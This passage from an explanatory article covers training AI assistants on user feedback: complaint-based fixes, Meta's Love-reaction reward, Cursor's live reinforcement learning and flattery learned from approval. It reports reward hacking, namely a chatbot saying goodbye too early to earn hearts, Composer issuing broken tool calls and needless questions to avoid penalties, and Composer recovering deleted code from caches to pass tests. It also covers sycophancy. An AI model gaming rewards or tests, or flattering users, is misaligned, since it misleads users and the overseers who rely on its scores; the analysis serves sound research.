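| Inserted errors, large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, small | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For the small model on inserted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7 and 77.9 per cent instead of the figures in its tables.)

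On cases with inserted errors, the small model's fix rate rose by 32 percentage points when the user explained the solution, by 17 when the user named the problem, and by 10 even when the user only said that the answer was wrong.

The judge could detect the errors when the answers were otherwise almost identical, choosing the original over the corrupted version at least 96 per cent of the time. It had trouble when the two answers also differed in style. Models that didn't have the complaint made more changes to wording and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge favoured the added polish.

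They also found that a model is more likely to misjudge faults it can't repair unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's answers, it chose the fixed answer 87.7 per cent of the time if it had been able to repair the same fault alone, and 72.2 per cent if it had needed the user's complaint. This supports using different models to propose and grade repairs, but a second model may not be independent enough. On the faults that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Flash's answers no better than Flash did (54.6 and 54.4 per cent).

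The evidence is much stronger for the inserted errors than for the real complaints. When people repeated the check on whether an answer had dealt with the complaint, their agreement with the model was high for inserted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but weak for real ones (0.24, on 63 cases). The figures of 34 and 54 per cent depend on that check, because it determines which answer should have won. If it was often wrong, the judge may sometimes have been right to choose the other answer. The check also favours models that saw the complaint, since it tests whether they followed it. The answers were too long and specialised for people to compare the pairs directly.

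The reply also doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Liu and colleagues' grader did no better than chance even when it had read the complaint, although it was an older reward model. Liu and colleagues also trained on all kinds of complaints, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed the more than half that reflected one user's taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved answers without training any model, so they expect the benefit to carry over to training but haven't shown that it does. Settling the question would require training a model on the filtered complaints and measuring success without relying on a language model's preferences.

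The shop can avoid most of the dispute when a program can check the result. A judge may prefer a recommendation of the wrong boots because it is well written, but the writing doesn't affect the result of the basket test.

### Two ways to learn from conversations

Some researchers train models directly on users' follow-up messages, without developers first turning them into tests. This differs from training a reward model on clicks because users can explain in a message what was wrong.

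Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. The main version works like this:

1. A language model finds messages in which the user tries again and gives feedback. These made up 26.5 per cent of user messages in WildChat.
2. The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrites its earlier answer using the follow-up.
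3. A reward model scores both answers, and the researchers discard any rewrite that scores below the original. A second filter removes other low-quality examples.
4. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences, called a persona.
5. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely, given the request and the persona. The method, direct preference optimisation, learns from such pairs without a separate reward model.

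Many requests get no follow-up. For those, the model generates 64 answers, a reward model that is given the persona scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair.

An LLM judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones, using later conversations from 100 users. Llama won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons before training, 46.3 per cent after training on rewrites made without the follow-up, and 52.0 per cent after training on rewrites that used it. The persona-based version won 51.3 per cent. Ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 73 and 74 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out a wrong step in a mathematical solution without correcting it, and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

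Much of the improvement came from rewriting answers, even without the follow-ups, which added about six points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test without user histories, the follow-ups added almost nothing (35.2 against 34.7 per cent). Filtering mattered far more. Jin and colleagues report a gain of 23.4 points on the user-based test with the reward-model filter and 2.5 without it. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues, who didn't filter in this way, got worse results. But if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about graders, the filter probably discards some real corrections because they are less polished.

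*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation, without the rewrite or the reward model. In self-distillation, the model learns from its own behaviour when it has extra information, in this case the user's next message.

1. Take the conversation so far (x), the answer (y) and the user's next message (o).
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each token of the answer, given only the conversation. A token is a word or part of a word.
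3. Add the user's next message to the prompt, labelled as a future message, and calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Compare the two probabilities for each token.
5. Train the model to make tokens with a positive score more likely and tokens with a negative score less likely.

The score of the i-th token is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

where π is the probability that the model assigns and y_<i stands for the tokens before the i-th. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Once the model has seen the objection, it finds the extra words less probable. If the probability of one of them fell from 0.6 to 0.06, its score would be log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training would discourage it. An unrelated next message hardly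 changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for their feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
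| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent for the selected conversations. Scores rose by about one point on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, where a program can check the answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the improvement. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts. Training it only to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying those answers doesn't explain the benefit.

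The method relies on the model to interpret the user's message, and the formula doesn't check whether the user is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A company using it would first have to remove conversations containing such attempts.

### When learning on the job fails

Both studies trained models on old conversations, mostly in a single round. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) instead tested a model that learned from its own work every night. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is small enough to run on a phone. Each day it attempted 30 purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts counted as successes, and the model trained on those overnight. Its progress was measured with an exam of 50 other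 purchases, scored from 0 to 100. The study covers 127 runs, some lasting a year.

The first experiment compared judges over 14 days, with up to five runs for each:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 7 | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true result of the purchase | 62 | 63 |
| The model's own judgement | 55 | 27 |
| The model's own judgement after hearing the customer | 45 | 23 |

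Models that didn't learn scored 14 on day 14. The model improved almost as fast when it judged itself as when it was given the true result, but then it lost most of the gain. In year-long runs, models that judged themselves after receiving the customer's response ended at an average of 5, while a single run with the true result ended at 61.

Kongsilp then gave the decision to a separate model that read only the request and the customer's reaction. That model wasn't trained during a run, so the shopping model couldn't influence it. This worked fairly well when customers said plainly whether the purchase was right. More realistic customers sometimes thanked the assistant for trying and left with nothing, and an improved version of the separate model mistook some of these thanks for approval. Three of the five runs with the improved version collapsed to between 0 and 3 after the first night.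 In each of those three, the shopping model had trained on one to three of these misread failures.

The next version of the reader first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8 per cent. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had only about two attempts a day to learn from, compared with about 20 when the true result was used instead of the reader. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few attempts caused the decline.

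Interpreting feedback more accurately can't help when the customer doesn't know the result. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked. They often sincerely thanked it for failed work, and 80 per cent of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. After training on the accepted conversations, a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 4 per cent of its exam tasks, down from 23 per cent. Training on conversations selected by their true results also lowered its score, to 13 per cent, so the misleading thanks weren't the only problem. About three quarters of those correct examples involved airline bookings, and the model got worse at other tasks.

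Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, those with a higher share of failures in their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures, which then become its training examples. The first night gives better evidence, since the models had all started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model learned from at least one failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and its model had never learned anything.

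The shop shouldn't expect the same numbers. Kongsilp designed the simulated shoppers, and the final reader was built to catch a mistake they had exposed. The model mostly learned to complete purchases, which it did on 19 per cent of exam tasks at first and 99 per cent after two weeks with the true result as judge. The quality of the purchases hardly changed. A large model that can already buy boots has less to gain and may be harder to ruin. But like the simulated shoppers, the shop's customers say thank you before they know whether the boots leak, so the shop should train on a thanked order only after the return period has ended.

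### Corrections for everyone and personal preferences

A correction can be right for one user but wrong for others. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If developers trained a shared model on that correction, other people who asked for pasta might get vegan recipes.

The researchers separated the two kinds by using a language model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9 per cent as applying to all of them. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86 per cent, disagreed with 7 per cent and couldn't judge the rest. That level of agreement is good enough for choosing which conversations to read, but someone should check a correction before it changes the product for everyone.

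Popular preferences aren't corrections that apply to every user, either. Jin and colleagues found that, of 5,000 WildChat users, 50 per cent preferred full answers, 36 per cent preferred concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. A developer can reasonably make the more common preference the default, but many people will need a different setting.

A correction should go to the narrowest place that covers everyone it applies to:

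| What the customer says | Who it applies to | Where to store it |
|---|---|---|
| "These are only water-repellent" | Everyone | A test case, and the search tool |
| "You should have told me nothing fits my budget" | Everyone | A test case, and the assistant's instructions |
| "This boot runs a size small" | Everyone, if other buyers confirm it | The catalogue entry |
| "I never wear leather" | This customer | A profile that she can read, edit and delete |
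| "Size 44, they're for my father" | This order | The current conversation only |

Developers could instead store personal preferences in the model's weights, with a separate version for each customer. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, an LLM judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85 per cent of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adjusted. The adapted model did at least as well as a model that had the user's full preferences in its prompt. However, the same language model played the user and judged the answers, and few customers shopping for boots will have 50 exchanges with an agent. A written profile takes effect at once, and the customer can read it.

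Profiles can also make an assistant worse at following requests. When Jin and colleagues gave their trained model a user's persona along with the request, its personalisation score rose from 54.6 to 62.5 per cent, but its score for following the request fell from 45.5 to 44.5. The drop is small, but the shop should make sure the current request takes priority over the profile. If a customer whose profile rules out leather asks for leather boots for her father, the assistant should find them and leave her profile unchanged.

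## Training the agent on live user signals

Most of the training methods described so far use stored conversations or simulated customers. Some companies instead run reinforcement learning on the reactions of people using the product. Meta and Cursor have both described how they do this and what went wrong. The companies reported the results themselves, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments.

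### Meta's Love reaction

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more of these reactions. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. About 0.1 per cent of replies receive a heart, but Meta has enough traffic to collect many of them.

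To test whether reactions were linked to long-term satisfaction, the researchers compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-point rise in the heart ratio went with 8 per cent higher odds of returning, compared with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down. If 40 per cent of users normally came back, 8 per cent higher odds would raise that to about 42 per cent. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but the results are still correlations, since people who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

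The researchers then built a reward model from one million replies, each labelled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They raised the share of hearts to 10 per cent, because with the natural share a model could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by always predicting "no heart". They started from Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller language models, and replaced its output layer with one that gives a single probability, p. The model reads up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the reply. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

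L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the label. If the model gives a reply a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 if the reply received a heart and 0.1 if it didn't. The output is useful for ranking replies, but 0.1 doesn't mean one user in ten would give a heart, because hearts were about 100 times as common in the training data as in real use.

When a user hearts an answer, there is no second answer to compare it with. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by deleting one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A model trained on the remaining good-or-bad labels was about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. However, those labels came from people who had compared both answers, so the test doesn't cover bias from users choosing when to react.

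The reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed requests had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live Love rate across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been through Love training. Meta could therefore predict before a release whether a new version would receive more hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, which users seldom reward.

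For the reinforcement learning, the researchers added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on annotators' judgements. Each of the three reward models had its own set of requests. For each request, the chatbot, based on Llama 3 70B, drafted four replies and trained on the one that scored highest, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The researchers varied the weight for Love and kept helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3.

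| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live Love rate compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live rates come from an A/B test with at least a million user messages per version, and Meta reports both gains as statistically significant. At the higher weight, hearts rose from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

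Meta reports that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent with the lower weight and 16 per cent with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in this type of reward model. If the scores are on the scale used in training, the higher weight's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56 per cent of the time. For the lower weight, the figure would be about 52 per cent. The lower weight gained about a third as many hearts as the higher one but lost much less helpfulness, so it was probably the better trade-off.

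### Why the chatbot learned to end conversations

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, so many hearts go to the chatbot's farewell. In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. Users probably weren't reacting to the farewell itself, but the reward model could only learn that farewells and hearts went together. Reinforcement learning then trained the chatbot to say goodbye in conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the higher Love weight repeatedly said goodbye.

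Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight. But even at the lower weight, the chatbot said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, and both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one of the paper's lower-weight examples, the chatbot responds to a greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. It is probably safer to treat the lower weight as a milder case of the same problem.

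The training set-up made this easier in two ways. It scored one reply at a time, so it did not penalize a premature goodbye for cutting off help the user would have received later. Each reward model also had its own requests, so training apparently did not use the helpfulness score to choose between replies to the Love requests.

Shorter conversations can also raise the measured rate without satisfying more users. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten replies each receive ten hearts in total, a rate of 0.1 per cent. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight replies and still receives ten hearts, the rate rises by 25 per cent, to 0.125 per cent. The shop would have the same problem if it measured thumbs-up per message, and could avoid it by counting satisfied customers or completed orders.

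The predicted scores ranked all three versions in the right order, even after the chatbot had been trained to maximise them. A more accurate reward model might have penalised a goodbye after a greeting, but it would still have favoured cheerful replies over helpful ones, because those are mostly what users give hearts to. Hearts also often come at the end of a conversation. The earlier BlenderBot experiment instead selected replies that tended to draw joyful answers, which require the conversation to continue, and this made the bot ask more questions.

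### Keeping user signals out of the main reward

Another Meta team later decided not to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or a heart, or complain. They found four biases:

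| What users do | What a model trained on it can learn |
|---|---|
| Ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer | Give long answers instead of asking |
| Give a thumbs-up at the end, among thanks and good wishes | Flatter the user |
| React more positively in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play | Recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply |
| React to how the whole conversation has gone | Judge the earlier mood instead of the latest reply |

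The team therefore based its main reward on comparisons by trained annotators. It used the predictions for "continues" and "thumbs-up" only to help choose which replies to real users' messages to train on. This limits the damage because the model imitates a fixed set of replies and can't keep finding new ways to raise the scores.

A reward based on annotators' judgements can also go wrong. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated version 12's replies higher than the previous version's replies 70.7 per cent of the time, above the usual range of 50 to 65 per cent. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. In a one-week A/B test, the number of days on which people used the characters hardly changed (+0.05 per cent), and the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. Emoji use had also jumped. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above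 65 per cent, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a warning of over-optimisation. The warning is useful, but the limit is based on a handful of releases and one clear failure, so teams working on other products would need to find their own.

Reward models also become outdated. One trained on annotations up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 72.5 per cent of the time in that month's batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2 per cent of the time in October's. For conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A developer who keeps optimising against the same reward model for months may therefore be using a score that no longer reliably reflects which replies people prefer.

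The team judged success by how often and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight versions released after launch did better on these measures than the model they replaced. More use doesn't show that people were better off, though it may be a reasonable goal for entertainment.

### Ways to combine user signals with other rewards

Suppose the shopping assistant can answer a greeting with "What are you looking for?" or with a warm goodbye. In this invented example, the scores run from 0 to 1:

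| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Goodbye | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The goodbye scores higher because its high approval makes up for its low helpfulness. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting approval only when a reply meets a minimum helpfulness score. With a minimum of 0.7, the goodbye would get no credit for approval and would score 0.42. They haven't tested this rule, and it works only if the helpfulness model scores unnecessary goodbyes below the minimum.

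Another option is to train on the rewards one after the other. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition and Applied Compute used this method for an agent that finds bugs in new code. Their user signal was how long staff waited for the agent before switching to something else. They turned these waiting times into a penalty that rises with the share of people who would already have switched. For example, if 40 per cent had switched within 30 seconds, a 30-second check would get a penalty of about 0.4.

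When the researchers trained for bug detection and speed together, the model tended to become fast but shallow and missed real bugs. They got a better model by training for detection alone, then adding a penalty for slowness in a much shorter second phase. Early in that phase, the model became faster with little loss of accuracy. The loss grew later, so they could choose where to stop. In their own tests, the agent matched Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs like those in its training data but was well behind on bugs from Cognition's own code.

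Some of the staff's complaints led to changes outside the reward. The agent kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition, but it had no efficient tool for this. Feng and colleagues gave it one and retrained it. Raising the penalty for false alarms would have punished the agent for skipping a check it couldn't easily do.

### Cursor Tab and the decision to stay silent

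Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. Too many bad suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing.

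If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion when its chance of success is above 25 per cent and staying silent otherwise. A developer who wanted a threshold of 40 per cent would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

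Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, a type of reinforcement learning that uses this formula:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

J is the average reward, θ is the model's weights, s is the code the programmer is working on, and a is the suggestion, which can be none. R is the reward, and π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to change the weights. The training algorithm makes each rewarded suggestion more likely and each punished one less likely, in proportion to the reward.

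The average, E, has to cover suggestions made by the current model, known as on-policy data. After an update, the logs contain the previous model's suggestions. If the previous model made a certain risky suggestion once in 100 cases and the new model makes it 20 times in 100, developers can correct for the difference by counting each logged example 20 times. But then a single lucky acceptance can push the model in the wrong direction. Limiting the weight given to each example reduces this risk but makes the correction less accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how a live metric at YouTube worsened by 0.5 per cent when the company loosened this limit.

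Cursor mostly avoids the problem by collecting new data quickly. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in September 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. Meta's character team also found that training on requests to the latest version, rather than to earlier ones, raised use per active user by 10.6 per cent.

According to Jain, the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming people otherwise worked as before. The model had mainly stopped making suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That helps someone trying to concentrate, but acceptance is recorded before any later edits, and programmers may accept a flawed suggestion because fixing it is less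 work than typing the code themselves.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version's work.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards.
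3. The training algorithm updates all the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through stored tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to check that it hasn't become clearly worse.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users and starts again.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but it finds users much harder to simulate than computers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano also says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently. Live sessions avoid both problems, but their rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would add to the difficulty and the risk of over-optimisation.

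In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Waiting time also fell by 10.3 per cent, which may partly explain the drop in complaints. Cursor gives no baseline rates, number of users or margin of error, so it is hard to judge how large or certain the gains are. Because part of the training reward comes from edits, the increase in kept edits may simply reflect what the training rewarded. An independent measure, such as bugs found a month later, would be better evidence of good code.

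### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending requests called tool calls, which must be correctly formed. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

The model learned to make broken calls, even though discarded examples earn no reward, because its probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose that on a hard task it makes a valid attempt 95 per cent of the time and a broken call 5 per cent of the time. Most valid attempts fail, and each failure makes valid attempts less likely. Broken calls gain some of the lost probability because they are discarded and so are never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

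Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward function asking never became worse than editing. Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it, but didn't explain the change in its post.

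Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer for a change and gets a needless question loses time and still has no edit. Meta's thumbs-up classifier had the opposite bias. It undervalued clarifying questions because users waited for the final answer before giving a thumbs-up. In both cases, the developers had failed to both credit the question for the result it led to and penalize it for the delay.

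A missing reward score is harmless only if the agent can't cause it. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), which covers training a model to suggest searches in an online shop, describes a reward service that failed on about 1.8 per cent of calls. The developers retried each failed call up to three times and, if it still failed, gave the example a reward of zero. This was reasonable because most of the failures presumably came from the network. If long or strange suggestions had caused them, the model could have learned to produce more such suggestions.

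### Whether live users keep the agent honest

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, including any flaw in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users, who are trying to get something done, than in a simulation, where a cheating model gets a higher score. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack works like a bug report for the training system.

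The argument is sound when users notice the failure and their reaction affects the reward. A programmer whose agent keeps asking questions will probably complain or do the work by hand. Even then, Cursor caught the falling edit rate through its own monitoring. Users' behaviour supplied the evidence, but an employee had to decide that fewer edits was a bad sign.

Users gave the over-optimised version of Meta's chatbot 28 per cent more hearts, although it sometimes said goodbye to people who had only just arrived. Those people had little effect on the reward, because a reply that made someone leave in annoyance counted as "no heart", just like the 999 in 1,000 replies that normally receive none. The researchers discovered the problem by reading conversations and counting farewells.

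The argument fails altogether for faults that users can't see. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a failing test, and it writes the expected answer into the code instead of correcting the calculation. The test passes, the programmer keeps the edit and the agent gets a positive reward. In most of the conversations accepted for training in Kongsilp's customer-service simulation, the agent had failed but the customer had sincerely praised it. A model may even learn to influence users' feedback, as models have in experiments with simulated users.

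A five-hour cycle makes late discoveries harder to use. If a bug appears two weeks after the edit that caused it, Cursor could have released more than 60 newer versions by then. The bug can still become a test case or a negative example, but the updates in between may already have rewarded similar edits.

In later work, Cursor looked for faults that no reward reveals. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, the company deleted features from real software and had the model rebuild them, using tests to decide the reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode (the machine-readable form of a program) to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's monitoring agents found these workarounds by examining how the model had solved the tasks.

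Developers who train on live signals should also review a random sample of rewarded work and track simple behaviours such as edits, questions, refusals, farewells and invalid tool calls. A sudden change in one of these is often easier to spot than a fall in quality, and it can appear while the reward is still rising.

### When a task takes hours

In March 2026, most of Composer's users responded within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work more in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Users will then give fewer verdicts, but each will be on a finished result, which is easier to judge than an isolated edit. An agent on four-hour tasks receives at most one twenty-fourth as many verdicts per hour of work as an agent on ten-minute tasks.

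A long task can also outlast the version of the model that started it. With releases every five hours, a six-hour task would end after its model had been replaced, so its data would always be at least slightly out of date. The developers would have to release new versions less often or correct for the difference between versions.

The larger difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which steps caused the result. When the whole task gets a single reward, the basic policy gradient multiplies every step's gradient by the same number. If an agent makes 200 good decisions and one mistake that makes the task fail, training discourages all 201. If it runs a pointless search but still succeeds, training encourages the search. These errors cancel out only over many tasks.

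Suppose a bad step lowers an agent's chance of success from 80 to 78 per cent. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a developer would need about 6,600 tasks with the step and as many without it to detect the difference reliably from outcomes alone, though someone reading the log could identify the mistake in a single task.

Cursor uses this kind of local information in training Composer 2.5, whose tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It calls the method targeted textual feedback. In Cursor's example, the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so training on the result alone would do little to correct it. The method instead works like this:

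1. Find the message in which the agent went wrong.
2. Insert a short hint just before it, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
3. Calculate how probable the model finds each possible next token with the hint. The missing tool becomes less likely and a suitable one more likely.
4. Remove the hint and train the model to move its normal probabilities towards the hinted ones, for that message only.
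5. Continue to train on the final reward for the whole task.

This resembles the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but Cursor uses a hint that describes the desired behaviour instead of the user's next message. Cursor also applies the hint to a chosen point, which may be hours before the user sees the result.

The difficult part of this method is finding the mistake and writing the hint. Both are easy when there is an error message, but harder when the agent chose a poor plan early on and carried it out perfectly. A wrong hint would also train the model to make a mistake. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool use, but it doesn't report how much the hints improved the model.

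In the boots order, the customer complains only after the assistant has filled the basket, but the shop could insert the hint "Check that the description confirms every requirement" just before the assistant chooses a product.

### A reward for the shopping assistant

Suppose the shop wants the assistant to order a product only if the customer is at least 80 per cent likely to keep it. Using Cursor Tab's method, the shop would give the assistant a reward of 0.2 for a kept order, −0.8 for a returned one and 0 for no order. The expected reward for ordering is then p − 0.8, where p is the probability that the customer keeps the product.

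To avoid Composer's problem with needless questions, the shop subtracts 0.05 from the reward for each question and counts the reward from the order that follows toward the question. If p is 0.70, ordering immediately has an expected reward of 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. If asking about the customer's shoe width would raise p to 0.95, asking first has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the assistant should ask. If p is already 0.93, ordering immediately has an expected reward of 0.13, and asking the same question would lower it to 0.10, so the assistant should order without asking.

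The shop would need several other rules to make this reward hard to game:

- An invalid search by the assistant counts as a failure, but a network fault doesn't count at all.
- Products that customers can't return stay out of the training data.
- Reviewers check a random sample of kept orders against the customer's request. A wrong product counts as a return even if the customer kept it.
- The developers track how many requests end without an order, because the assistant can avoid every negative reward by giving up.

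Even with these rules, the shop shouldn't copy Cursor's five-hour cycle. It has to wait several weeks for returns, and a few thousand orders a week would give it too little data for frequent updates. The same reward is more useful for comparing versions of the assistant each month. If the shop later has enough orders, it can train the assistant in occasional large batches and rerun every test before customers use the new version.

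## Flattery and manipulation learned from user approval

Rewarding an assistant for orders that customers keep ties its reward partly to the quality of the boots. If it is rewarded for approval instead, it can earn more by improving the customer's opinion of its answer without finding better boots. Developers can unintentionally train a model to do this, as Meta did when its chatbot learned to say goodbye too early and OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it rolled back.

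### Why approval favours agreement, reassurance and concealment

Training on user approval makes a model more likely to repeat whatever preceded a good rating. If a customer says her suede boots will be fine in the rain, she will find agreement more pleasant than correction. If she worries that she spent too much, reassurance makes her feel better at once, while advice to return the boots gives her a chore. If her order fails, she blames an assistant that admits it but thanks one that says "All done", because she can't see the order system. She gives her rating before she experiences the consequences, so the reward doesn't reflect them.

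According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases flattery when the reward model scores answers that affirm the user's view above answers that correct it. The paper describes this as a tilt in the reward. Suppose 20 per cent of an assistant's drafts agree with a customer's mistake, and the reward model scores every one of them above every correction. The best-scoring of five drafts will then agree with the mistake 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the best of 20 will agree 99 per cent of the time. Real reward models are less consistent, so the effect would be weaker. Developers can measure the tilt before training by using the reward model to score pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting, to questions that contain a user's mistake.

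### Flattering one customer in 50

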